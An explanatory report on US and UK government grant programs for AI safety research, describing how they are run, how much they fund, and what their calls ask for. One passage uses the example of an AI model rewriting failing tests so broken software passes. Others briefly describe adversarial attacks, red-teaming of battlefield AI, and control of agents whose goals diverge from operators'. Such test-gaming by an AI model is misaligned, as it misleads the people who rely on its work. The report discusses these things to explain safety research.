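# Government grant programs for AI safety research and their early record

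## What the programs are and who runs them

Government grant programs for AI safety research pay people outside government to make artificial intelligence systems safer or to gather evidence about how safe they are. A few public bodies run them, chiefly in the United States and the United Kingdom. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which runs time-limited research programs for the military, launched a program in 2017 on vehicles and drones whose software learns from data. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research mostly at universities, followed in 2023. Two British bodies started programs in 2024: the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder whose design partly follows DARPA's. By mid-2026 the four had launched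 at least ten such programs, six of them American.

The programs' managers mean quite different things by "safety". A DARPA team might try to stop a sticker from confusing a drone's camera, while an AISI grantee might study whether a future system will do what its makers want. The two projects have little in common apart from the underlying machine learning. A result that counts as success in one program may be irrelevant to another.

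### Grants, contracts and in-house research

A research grant is money that a public body gives an institution for a project of public value, usually one the institution's researchers proposed. The funder receives reports, and other scientists can read the findings. With a contract, by contrast, the government buys something it has specified, and the supplier must deliver it. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, a US agency signs a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for its own use, and makes a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose. If it expects to take a substantial part in the work, it signs a cooperative agreement, which otherwise resembles a grant. In-house research needs none of these agreements because the government employs the scientists and sets their tasks.

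"Grant program" is a loose name for this group. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, a call for a program on deceptive attacks, allowed the agency to award contracts, cooperative agreements, grants or "other transactions", which are agreements outside the usual procurement rules. Intel was the prime contractor for one GARD team, working with the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, Kitware (2025) announced a contract to run tests and evaluation for a later DARPA program. The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes grants, but according to its *Grants* page, one fund normally pays monthly in arrears, and only against reports on milestones. A university funded on those terms has obligations close to a supplier's. These differences matter most when adding up the money or determining what a recipient had promised to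 deliver.

### Why governments pay

The economic case is the usual one for public funding of basic research. If a university team finds a cheap way to detect that a model is concealing something, every developer can use the method, and people who have never heard of it are safer. No firm can charge everyone who benefits, so firms seeking a return will spend less on such work than it is worth. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues more narrowly that military problems lack "immediate commercial payoff", which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, likewise called alignment "under-resourced". But the same press release describes trust as one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI, which gives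 firms their own reason to pay for the research, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all back AISI's alignment fund. The economic case therefore supports some public spending but cannot settle how much, and it is strongest for research that companies would leave undone. AISI applies roughly that test when it asks applicants to one of its funds for research that would not otherwise happen.

### Alignment, robustness, assurance and systemic safety

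Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer tells an AI assistant to fix software that fails its tests, and the assistant instead rewrites the tests so that the broken software passes. The assistant could have fixed the software but pursued the wrong goal. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the AI Security Institute says an aligned system should also avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. It warns that methods that work on current models may fail as systems grow more capable.

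Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to work correctly when someone tries to fool it. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the standard example of a stop sign with small visual alterations. A human driver still sees a stop sign, but the machine-learning system in a self-driving car reads it as a 45 mph speed limit. An attacker who knows how the model works can design such alterations.

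Assurance is evidence, from proof, testing or monitoring, that a system will behave safely under stated conditions. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a small test aircraft taxiing on an airfield under the control of learned software. A separate safety mechanism monitored the camera feed. It steered the aircraft around any obstacle it detected, and if something obscured the camera, it stopped the aircraft until it was safe to continue. The engineers had to show only that this mechanism would catch the errors that mattered, not that the learned software would never make any.

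Systemic AI safety concerns the institutions and infrastructure in which people deploy AI, rather than the model itself. For example, a dozen investment firms might each buy a trading model that passes its own tests. If all the models respond to the same bad news by selling at once, the market can fall sharply even though none of them has malfunctioned. Researchers in this area look for safeguards in the market's rules as much as in the software.

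A system can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, a model whose objective matches its user's may still misclassify a doctored road sign. Even if nobody can fool a model, it may reliably optimize for the wrong objective.

### The science agency: NSF

Public funders of AI safety research come in three kinds, which differ mainly in who chooses the research problem. At a peer-reviewed science agency such as NSF, researchers mostly choose it themselves. The agency announces a broad topic, scientists propose projects, and other scientists review the proposals. NSF's program directors run the competition and leave the research largely to the recipients.

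NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) in 2023 with two private partners, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. The program funded foundational research, mostly by university computer scientists, on systems with machine-learned parts. Researchers usually evaluate such systems on a fixed set of test examples, but NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* says this gives only "limited assurance" under untested conditions. The agency also acknowledged that a guarantee covering every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". It sought an intermediate standard, with guarantees against systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic settings, and monitoring after deployment for unforeseen hazards. Applicants could also propose ways to inspect a model's internal logic for behavior that outside testing would miss. Of the American programs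 before 2026, SLES came closest to the concerns of researchers who worry about advanced AI in general, rather than AI in particular military equipment.

### The program-manager agencies: DARPA and ARIA

DARPA hires technical experts for limited terms and lets each of them design and run programs. Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, said at a Center for Strategic and International Studies event that "everyone is on a clock at DARPA" and that ideas come from the program managers upward (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). Unlike NSF, Turek said, DARPA starts from a gap it perceives in military technology and funds people to work on it, though it may also pay for basic research or try to create a research community where none exists. Researchers therefore compete to solve a problem that the program manager has picked.

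DARPA's model gives a program one responsible person, a clear purpose and an end date. Sandeep Neema, for example, worked at the agency from July 2016 to September 2022 and conceived, developed and managed Assured Autonomy there, according to DARPA's *Dr. Sandeep Neema*. When a program ends, its results need to go to another body that will use them, a handover DARPA calls "transition".

**Assured Autonomy** began in August 2017 and covered driverless vehicles, drones and similar machines. According to DARPA (2017), existing safety standards were based on the assumption that a system stops learning once it enters service. Comparing accident rates with those of human drivers was impractical because it would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Neema's program sought "continual assurance", which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as provisional evidence of safety at the design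 stage that engineers then monitor and update while the machine operates. It funded teams that combined universities and companies, including Boeing, Northrop Grumman and the University of California, Berkeley.

**GARD** followed in February 2019 under Hava Siegelmann. Existing defenses against deceptive inputs protected models from specific, known attacks but failed against others. Siegelmann wanted defenses that covered broad classes of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and a common testbed for measuring defenses. The program started with image recognition and was to move on to video, audio and combinations of sensors. DARPA's *GARD* names IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago and the nonprofit MITRE among the participants.

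**Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)** is DARPA's program on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Patrick Shafto, its manager at the launch in May 2024, argued in DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) that current evaluations amount to quizzes, and that a model which answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. AIQ tests DARPA's hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement, can guarantee when a capability will appear and when it will not, which is a strong claim about systems that nobody yet understands well. The agency looked for mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and statisticians to build the theory, and for computational, cognitive and behavioral scientists to evaluate it, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's notice *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*.

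**Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)** began in March 2025 under Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who wanted to know what an enemy could do to AI systems in the field. Researchers had mostly attacked such systems in laboratories, with full access to the model and control over the data. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets the goal of building an exemplary "red team", a group that plays the attacker to find weaknesses. Its targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that, according to DARPA's *SABER*, the military could deploy within one to three years. The program pays specialists to develop attack techniques and tools. It covers "discriminative" AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, but not large language models.

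The four programs' subjects changed with the technology, from vehicles to image classifiers to language models. Alignment was not the main concern in any of them. DARPA's managers worried mostly about surprises from the environment or an enemy, and less about a system with aims of its own.

ARIA gives its programme directors a role much like that of DARPA's managers. Its **Safeguarded AI** program, launched in 2024, has the most mathematical agenda of the ten. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the program currently aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, including "cyber-physical" ones, in which computers control machinery. Researchers first describe in formal language the world in which a controller will act, and then write a specification of acceptable behavior. A "proof certificate" shows that the controller meets the specification in that modelled world,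 and a computer can check the certificate efficiently. ARIA has funded university specialists in probability, logic and category theory (the abstract mathematics of how structures fit together), as well as nonprofits and a few independent researchers. Much of the program's difficulty lies in capturing every relevant hazard in the model, because the proof does not cover hazards the model omits.

### The research institute that also makes grants: AISI

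The AI Security Institute (AISI) does research itself. The British government set it up to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...", according to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*. AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, so documents from 2024 use that name. It kept working on alignment after the government renamed it, and opened its largest program on the subject five months later.

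The in-house scientists at such an institute have a strong say in which problems get studied. They list questions they would like answered, help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and may advise a project while it runs. Grantees get a funder who knows the subject at first hand, which few ministries could offer, but who also has its own research priorities. AISI states that its Challenge Fund should support research "aligned with AISI's strategic focus areas", although it accepts proposals on other topics. A researcher who thinks the institute is asking the wrong questions would probably fare better with peer reviewers.

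The **Systemic Safety Grants** were the first grant scheme AISI delivered. The government announced them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the institute changed its name. They support research on how AI interacts with financial markets, healthcare, energy grids and other systems on which society depends. AISI wanted partnerships across disciplines, and between researchers, policymakers and industry, because the work requires knowledge of electricity grids or hospitals as much as knowledge of machine learning.

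The **Challenge Fund** opened in March 2025, a few weeks after AISI changed its name, and its subjects fit the new name. It pays researchers at universities and nonprofits, in Britain or abroad, to work on problems such as cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. AISI hopes to use some of the findings in its tests of AI models and its advice to policymakers.

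AISI leads the **Alignment Project**, which launched in July 2025 with the backing of a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and ARIA, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Some of the companies that help pay for the research therefore make the products it concerns. Their involvement brings in money and expertise, but it also gives outside readers some reason to ask who chose the projects. The project offers grants, computing power and introductions to private investors. It deliberately recruits from outside computer science. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

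### AI Forge

The newest program, **AI Forge**, combines features of all three kinds of funder. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a technology program led by DARPA, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the standards institute NIST. The center tests advanced models and is called US CAISI here because Canada's AI safety institute has the same initials. DARPA and NSF announced the resulting program in June 2026, with US CAISI as a close collaborator and Matthew Marge as DARPA's program manager. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's announcement accompanying the report of the same name, describes a planned forum of universities, AI companies and government bodies, administered by a nonprofit. The forum is to fund and manage projects led by university teams, which are to have access to computing power and models on the scale that leading AI companies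 use.

AI Forge began with three research areas: interpretability, which means making a model's behavior and decisions understandable to people; control, which covers ways to keep a system within human intent and correct it quickly; and adversarial robustness. DARPA promised to revise the agenda every six months, and the forum's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, now lists assurance as a fourth area. DARPA's plans for the forum also include alignment. The June report's section on control treats an agent whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent" as a problem for engineers to contain. None of the agency's four earlier programs focused mainly on that problem.

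US CAISI is the least settled of the partners. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department reformed it in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026). By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the center can add to AI Forge in that condition.

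| Program | Country | Launch year | Funder model | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | US | 2017 | Program-manager agency (DARPA) | Assurance for vehicles and drones that learn |
| GARD | US | 2019 | Program-manager agency (DARPA) | Adversarial robustness, starting with images |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US | 2023 | Peer-reviewed science agency (NSF), with philanthropic partners | Safety guarantees and monitoring for systems with learned parts |
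| Systemic Safety Grants | UK | 2024 | Research institute that makes grants (AISI) | Systemic AI safety |
| Safeguarded AI | UK | 2024 | Program-manager agency (ARIA) | Mathematical modelling and proof for critical systems |
| AIQ | US | 2024 | Program-manager agency (DARPA) | Mathematical guarantees for generative AI |
| SABER | US | 2025 | Program-manager agency (DARPA) | Attacks on battlefield AI, to find its weaknesses |
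| Challenge Fund | UK | 2025 | Research institute that makes grants (AISI) | AI security, misuse and safeguards |
| Alignment Project | UK | 2025 | Research institute that makes grants (AISI), with a coalition of backers | Alignment |
| AI Forge | US | 2026 | Joint program of DARPA and NSF with US CAISI, through a nonprofit forum | Interpretability, control, adversarial robustness and, later, assurance |

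## How much money there is and how to count it

Press releases for almost all of these programs gave a round funding figure. Adding these figures together will overestimate what researchers received, because some are maximums and others cover several years or include money from companies and charities. It helps to distinguish announced money, which a funder says is available; awarded money, which it has promised to named recipients in signed agreements; and spent money, which it has paid out.

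Announced money appears in press releases and calls for proposals, while awards appear in lists of winners and sometimes in public registers. Canada has a good register. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a C$27 million agreement with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, for work on AI safety from November 2024 to March 2029. The entry gives the recipient, value and dates, so the money has clearly been awarded, and it averages about C$6 million a year.

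Spending appears later, in annual accounts. AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports "outturn", the British term for actual spending. DSIT (2026) covers the year to March 2026, as does ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*. Such accounts cover a whole organization, so a grant scheme worth a few million pounds can be hard to find in them.

The gap between money awarded and money spent depends on how a funder pays. The AI Security Institute pays Challenge Fund grants in arrears, with only rare exceptions. A team with a £200,000 grant therefore normally starts work before it has received any money, and it may never receive the full sum if it misses its milestones or stops early.

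### AISI's two smaller funds

The amount announced for a grant program can be much larger than the amount first offered, as it was for the Systemic Safety Grants. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the minister responsible, promised "up to" £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. When applications opened that October, the first phase offered £4 million for around 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each. The rest would become available "in due course as further phases are launched", according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

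The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then chose 20 projects. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes their awards as seed grants, again of up to £200,000, for about a year's work. AISI can therefore have awarded at most £4 million in this phase, less than half of the £8.5 million in the headlines. The other £4.5 million had been announced but depended on later phases.

Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports an announced total of £5 million for the Challenge Fund. Grants range from £50,000 to £200,000. The total could pay for 25 projects at the top of the range or 100 at the bottom, so the number of grantees is a poor measure of funding without the grant amounts.

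### NSF's program and its private share

NSF planned to invest $20 million through SLES, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years. "Synergy" projects, which had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system, could receive up to $1.5 million over at most four years. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, with no more than five Foundation and four Synergy awards at each deadline. If every award were the maximum size, the five Foundation awards would total $4 million and the four Synergy awards $6 million, which together equal the annual budget.

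NSF's first awards went slightly over the plan, with $10.9 million announced for 11 projects, or about $990,000 each. That average overstates what a typical laboratory received, because six of the projects were partnerships between two or three institutions. Counting each institution's part in each project separately gives 18 shares averaging about $600,000, which had to last for up to three or four years.

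Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, to be passed on to research projects. In its call for proposals, NSF put the funding at "$20,000,000 total" and named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners. The $5 million was most likely part of the $20 million, which would make private money a quarter of the planned funding and NSF's own share up to $15 million. If the gift was additional, the program had $25 million to spend. Good Ventures may not have added a separate sum, since it pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Private money did not necessarily supply a quarter of the first $10.9 million, because NSF could have used the gift in either year. However the money was split, adding NSF's total to Open Philanthropy's total for the same period counts the $5 million twice.

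The second deadline, in January 2024, was supposed to add another $10 million, "subject to availability of funds". To find out how much NSF actually awarded, a reader can search the agency's public award database for "SLES", which every proposal title had to begin with, and add up the amounts. The dollar total will be correct, but the number of awards may exceed the number of projects, because collaborating universities may submit separate proposals for their parts of one project, and each part then has its own award.

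### The Alignment Project's £27 million

The AI Security Institute's largest fund is also the hardest to count. It opened in July 2025 with "over £15 million", and in February 2026 the institute reported another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced the largest known part of the increase, a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). The other £6.4 million or so came from Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the three other new backers, or from earlier backers who raised their contributions.

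#### Available or awarded?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has described the £27 million in several ways. When it announced its first 60 grants, it called the sum "total funding available for alignment research". In the accompanying UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised that the money "will now be made available". AISI describes "a global fund of over £27 million" on one version of the project's website and writes on another that over £27 million "were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round.

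These descriptions are compatible only if AISI committed all the money at once. It may not have, since in February 2026 it was still planning a second round for that summer and could reasonably have held some back. But OpenAI wrote that its contribution would increase the number of already vetted projects "that can be funded in the current round", which suggests that at least OpenAI's share went into the first 60 or so grants.

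Canada's contribution is small, but its accounts are clearer than the rest and show why the distinction matters. The Government of Canada (2025) announced C$1 million for the fund. In its call for applicants, CIFAR wrote "up to $1 million" and reserved the money for Canadian research. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, then reported four projects at C$165,000 each for one year, or C$660,000 in total, with a possible second year. About a third of the Canadian money therefore had no named project in February 2026, unless CIFAR meant it for computing or other support. A second year for all four projects would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada promised.

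If AISI included the full C$1 million in its £27 million, the amount awarded was a little below £27 million at that point. The other backers' contributions may have similar gaps. It seems safest to treat £27 million as an upper limit on what AISI and its partners awarded in the first round, and to assume they awarded most of it.

£27 million spread over 60 projects comes to £450,000 each. The average is lower if there are well over 60 projects, or if the total includes administration or computing. The AI Security Institute says the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The Canadian grants, at roughly £90,000 for the first year, are near the bottom of that range.

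#### Whose money is it?

The British government has not published the split between funders. Three British public bodies belong to the coalition: AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, which distributes much of the government's research funding. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million fund, and Canada contributed C$1 million, a little over £500,000. British taxpayers can therefore have contributed at most about £21 million.

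The real share is probably much lower. All three British bodies had joined by July 2025, so if the new partners supplied the whole £12 million increase, all the British public money is in the original £15 million. Subtracting Canada's part leaves at most £14.5 million, slightly more than half of the fund. The British amount could be lower still, because Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and other private backers had also joined by then and may have paid for some of the £15 million. The headline total is therefore a poor measure of what the British government spends on alignment research.

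Amazon Web Services also offered up to £5 million in computing credits at the launch, which are best counted as additional to the £15 million. The government listed grants and credits as separate kinds of support in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the official listing for applicants, the AI Security Institute described a £15 million fund and then set out computing as a separate benefit. CIFAR introduced the credits with the words "in addition". If the credits were instead part of the £15 million, which seems less likely, the upper limit on British public money under the same assumption would fall to about £9.5 million.

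Credits are also worth less than cash to most recipients. A mathematician who needs a research assistant, for example, cannot use them to hire one. Amazon presumably values the credits at its own prices, so providing £5 million of them costs it less than £5 million. The launch also promised venture capital from private funders, which should not be counted as grants because investors expect to own part of the company they fund.

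### ARIA, DARPA and AI Forge

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is larger than any of AISI's funds. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the whole program's announced size at £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's current total of £27 million. Adding the two figures may count some of ARIA's money twice, because ARIA also backs the Alignment Project.

The usual public figures for DARPA's programs are the budget requests that the Pentagon sends to Congress each year. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, because the program was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. A request is weaker evidence than an award, since Congress can appropriate more or less. The $10 million also covers only the last year of a program that began in 2019, so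 it doesn't show GARD's total cost. Anyone who wants totals for Assured Autonomy, AIQ or SABER has to add them up from the same budget documents, year by year.

The larger sums that DARPA and the White House mention are not safety budgets. DARPA reports investing more than $2 billion since 2018 through AI Next, a campaign to advance AI for national security. The president's budget for fiscal 2025 requested another $310 million for AI Forward, an initiative on "trustworthy technology". DefenseScoop reported that about 70 percent of DARPA's programs involve AI, machine learning or autonomy. Trustworthiness here includes a lot of work on making military systems perform well, and counting all of it as safety research would produce a total far larger than any other figure in this field.

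AI Forge capped projects in its first cycle at $1.5 million each, including salaries and university overhead, according to its published Q&A for applicants. An earlier request for information had given universities a range of $750,000 to $3 million. The cap excludes computing hardware and cloud costs, which applicants estimate separately and which have no fixed ceiling, so a project that relies heavily on advanced models could cost the government considerably more than $1.5 million. The forum's website lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects, so none of this money counts as awarded yet.

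The duration of these grants matters as much as their size. An AI Forge project can spend $1.5 million in 12 months, while the largest SLES projects could spread the same amount over four years, or $375,000 a year. The shorter grant suits a group that already has staff and can start at once, but a doctoral student needs support for longer than a year.

### The comparison with philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest charitable funder in the field. How public money compares with its giving depends heavily on what one counts. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, found that the funder spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a figure of $168 million for the same year.

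Coefficient Giving's figure is fourteen times Transformer's because it covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruiting and training people. Transformer's narrower count compares better with the Alignment Project, while the broader one is closer to what AISI's funds cover together. The Alignment Project's original £15 million (about $20 million) was more than a year of Open Philanthropy's alignment grants on the narrow count, but about an eighth of a year's giving on the broad one.

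Since then philanthropy has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million under the broad heading in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The announced totals of the four British programs since 2024 add up to just under £100 million (about $133 million), including the private contributions to the Alignment Project.

One charitable grant is now several times larger than AISI's largest fund. In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving had promised $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Both organizations confirm the figure. Resolution works on rigorous alignment research. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project opened.

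Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing. The base alone is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million. It includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, which, as with the public money, should not be counted twice. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

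The British government has more money for AI safety than its grant programs suggest, but most of it pays for things other than grants. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing AI systems, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not mention grants. AISI may pass some of the money to outside researchers, but until it does, the £120 million counts as the institute's own resources. The same package includes a £25 million "challenge fund" for British AI and cyber-security innovators, which is separate from AISI's Challenge Fund.

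### Are the sums too small to matter?

Critics say a few tens of millions for safety is very little compared with what companies spend on building AI. Quinn, writing on the technology site DIGIT, asked whether safety investment like the Alignment Project's can keep pace with the industry's "explosive growth". Resolution argues that the vast difference in capital between nonprofits and the leading AI companies has long held the field back, and that the companies' greater resources let them work faster.

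The usual reply is that modest sums have a large effect because the field is small. Transformer called the first £15 million "a meaningful addition to the ecosystem", and OpenAI ranks the enlarged fund among the largest ever for independent alignment research. OpenAI contributes to the fund it is praising, but the price of academic research supports the point. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported ten one-year Canadian grants of C$100,000, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. £27 million would pay for roughly 500 such grants.

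The reply was stronger in 2025, when the new Alignment Project could plausibly double the money for alignment research outside companies. A year later, Coefficient Giving was committing more than ten times the project's original budget in a single month, though across a broader set of subjects. Public funders can no longer claim to matter mainly because of the amount they add.

The public programs may still matter because of whom they fund. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own grantmaking. If that is right, a grant that brings an economist or a statistician into the field could be worth more than the same sum given to an established safety organization. Budget totals don't show whether the public programs are bringing in such people.

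| Program or grant | Announced | Awarded | Size of one grant | Known contributions from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £8.5m, with £4m in the first phase | 20 grants, £4m at most | Up to £200,000 | None named |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Not established | £50,000 to £200,000 | None named |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m, up from £15m | Over 60 grants, about £27m at most | £50,000 to £1m | £5.6m from OpenAI; up to C$1m from Canada; up to £5m in Amazon credits, probably on top; other shares unpublished |
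| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Not established | Not established | None named |
| SLES | $20m | $10.9m for the first 11 projects; later awards not included | Up to $800,000 or $1.5m | $5m from Open Philanthropy, probably within the $20m |
| GARD | $10m requested for fiscal 2024 alone | Not established | Not established | None named |
| AI Forge | Total not established | No active projects listed | Up to $1.5m for 12 months, plus computing | Shares not established |
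| *For comparison:* Canada's agreement with CIFAR | C$27m to March 2029 | C$27m | C$100,000 for a one-year Catalyst Grant | None named |
| *For comparison:* Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160m | $108m, plus $52m with conditions | One grant | None |

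## What the calls ask for and how projects are chosen

Whether a program brings new people into AI safety depends largely on what its call for proposals allows and how the funder chooses among the applications. These decisions affect each other. For example, a broad call can attract so many applicants that the funder has to reject most of them after a quick reading.

### Setting the scope

NSF wanted SLES research to lead to systems in which "safety is ensured with high levels of confidence". Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system and under what conditions it would hold. They also needed a technique for establishing how far the system met that standard, and a plan to validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work on real systems.

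NSF refused proposals that would improve safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy. For example, SLES would not fund a team to build a more accurate program for finding tumors in scans, even though fewer missed tumors would mean fewer harmed patients. It could fund a team to teach the program to recognize scans unlike any in its training data and pass them to a doctor. Almost every improvement to a model makes some failure rarer, so without such a rule a safety budget can easily become a general machine-learning budget. Reviewers still have the difficult task of judging whether a proposal's safety benefit is "primarily" a downstream effect.

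The strict terms also had a drawback, because they favored problems that engineers already know how to specify. It is much easier to write a precise safety property for a drone that must stay above a certain altitude than for an assistant that should never deceive its user. Alignment was still within the program's scope, since NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which was the subject of DARPA's GARD.

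UK AISI gave applicants to the Alignment Project much more freedom. Its *Our priority research areas* sets two goals. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them. The other is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. A project that addresses either goal is in scope, even if it concerns a problem AISI did not list.

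AISI arranged its suggested questions by discipline so that researchers could find those closest to their own work. According to OpenAI, the topics include computational complexity, economic and game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Complexity theorists study how someone with little computing power can check the work of someone with far more, and a person supervising a very capable AI system is in a similar position. Economists have long studied how to get good work from an agent who knows more than the employer. Cognitive scientists can help predict when human supervisors will misjudge what a system shows them.

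UK AISI wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, that it had deliberately chosen areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". That seems a sensible use of public money if AISI is right about which areas are underrated, because philanthropists already fund much of the rest.

AISI had a different reason to keep the scope of the Systemic Safety Grants broad, as it didn't yet know what the main problems were. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a guide for applicants, covers risks to the economy, infrastructure and sectors such as education, media, law and health over the next two to five years. AISI wanted to "crowdsource ideas" and find research groups that it had overlooked or underestimated. It planned to judge the first phase partly by whether the projects identified good directions for larger grants.

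DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for AIQ, is much more specific. It seeks methods that "enable mathematical guarantees on performance of generative AI" at three levels. At the lowest level, a team predicts how a model will perform on particular problems outside the tests it has already taken. The target is to come within 5 percent of the actual result, so if the model scores 80, the prediction should be between 76 and 84. The middle level covers whole classes of problems and combinations of them. At the highest level, the team must say which of several models will best handle a given class of problems, such as logical reasoning.

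The theory and its testing are separate technical areas, and no organization could work on both, so the theorists cannot grade their own results. The 5 percent target also makes it fairly easy to see whether a team has failed. But every team's work depends on the program's hypothesis that such guarantees are possible.

#### The AI Forge challenges

AI Forge has the most detailed agenda. DARPA's June 2026 report sets 15 challenges, five in each of three areas:

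| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior, at scale | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and ask for guidance | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without access to the model's internals | Record where each component of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who probe and adapt |
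| Automate explanations and verify them | Confine AI agents in secure "sandboxes" that limit their actions | Protect groups of agents when an enemy has subverted some of them |
| Make an agent's goals, plans and use of tools traceable | Correct an agent's course while it is running | Secure systems that keep learning in service |
| Evaluate AI-generated science that surpasses human expertise | Develop tests that predict performance in real missions | Create credible benchmarks for robustness |

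The list draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. NSF and US CAISI also gave guidance. Researchers working alone might not have known some of what these groups knew. For instance, the report warns that checking each of an agent's actions in advance can cause prohibitive delays, so it suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions.

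But when future users help write an agenda, their plans can also go unquestioned. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make such systems secure. The challenge doesn't invite research on whether the military should field them at all.

### Who may apply

NSF accepted SLES proposals only from American universities, colleges and nonprofit research organizations. The agency did not limit the number of proposals from one institution, but each researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and hold a senior role on no more than two awards over the program's life. These rules spread the money among more people without making departments at the same institution compete for permission to apply.

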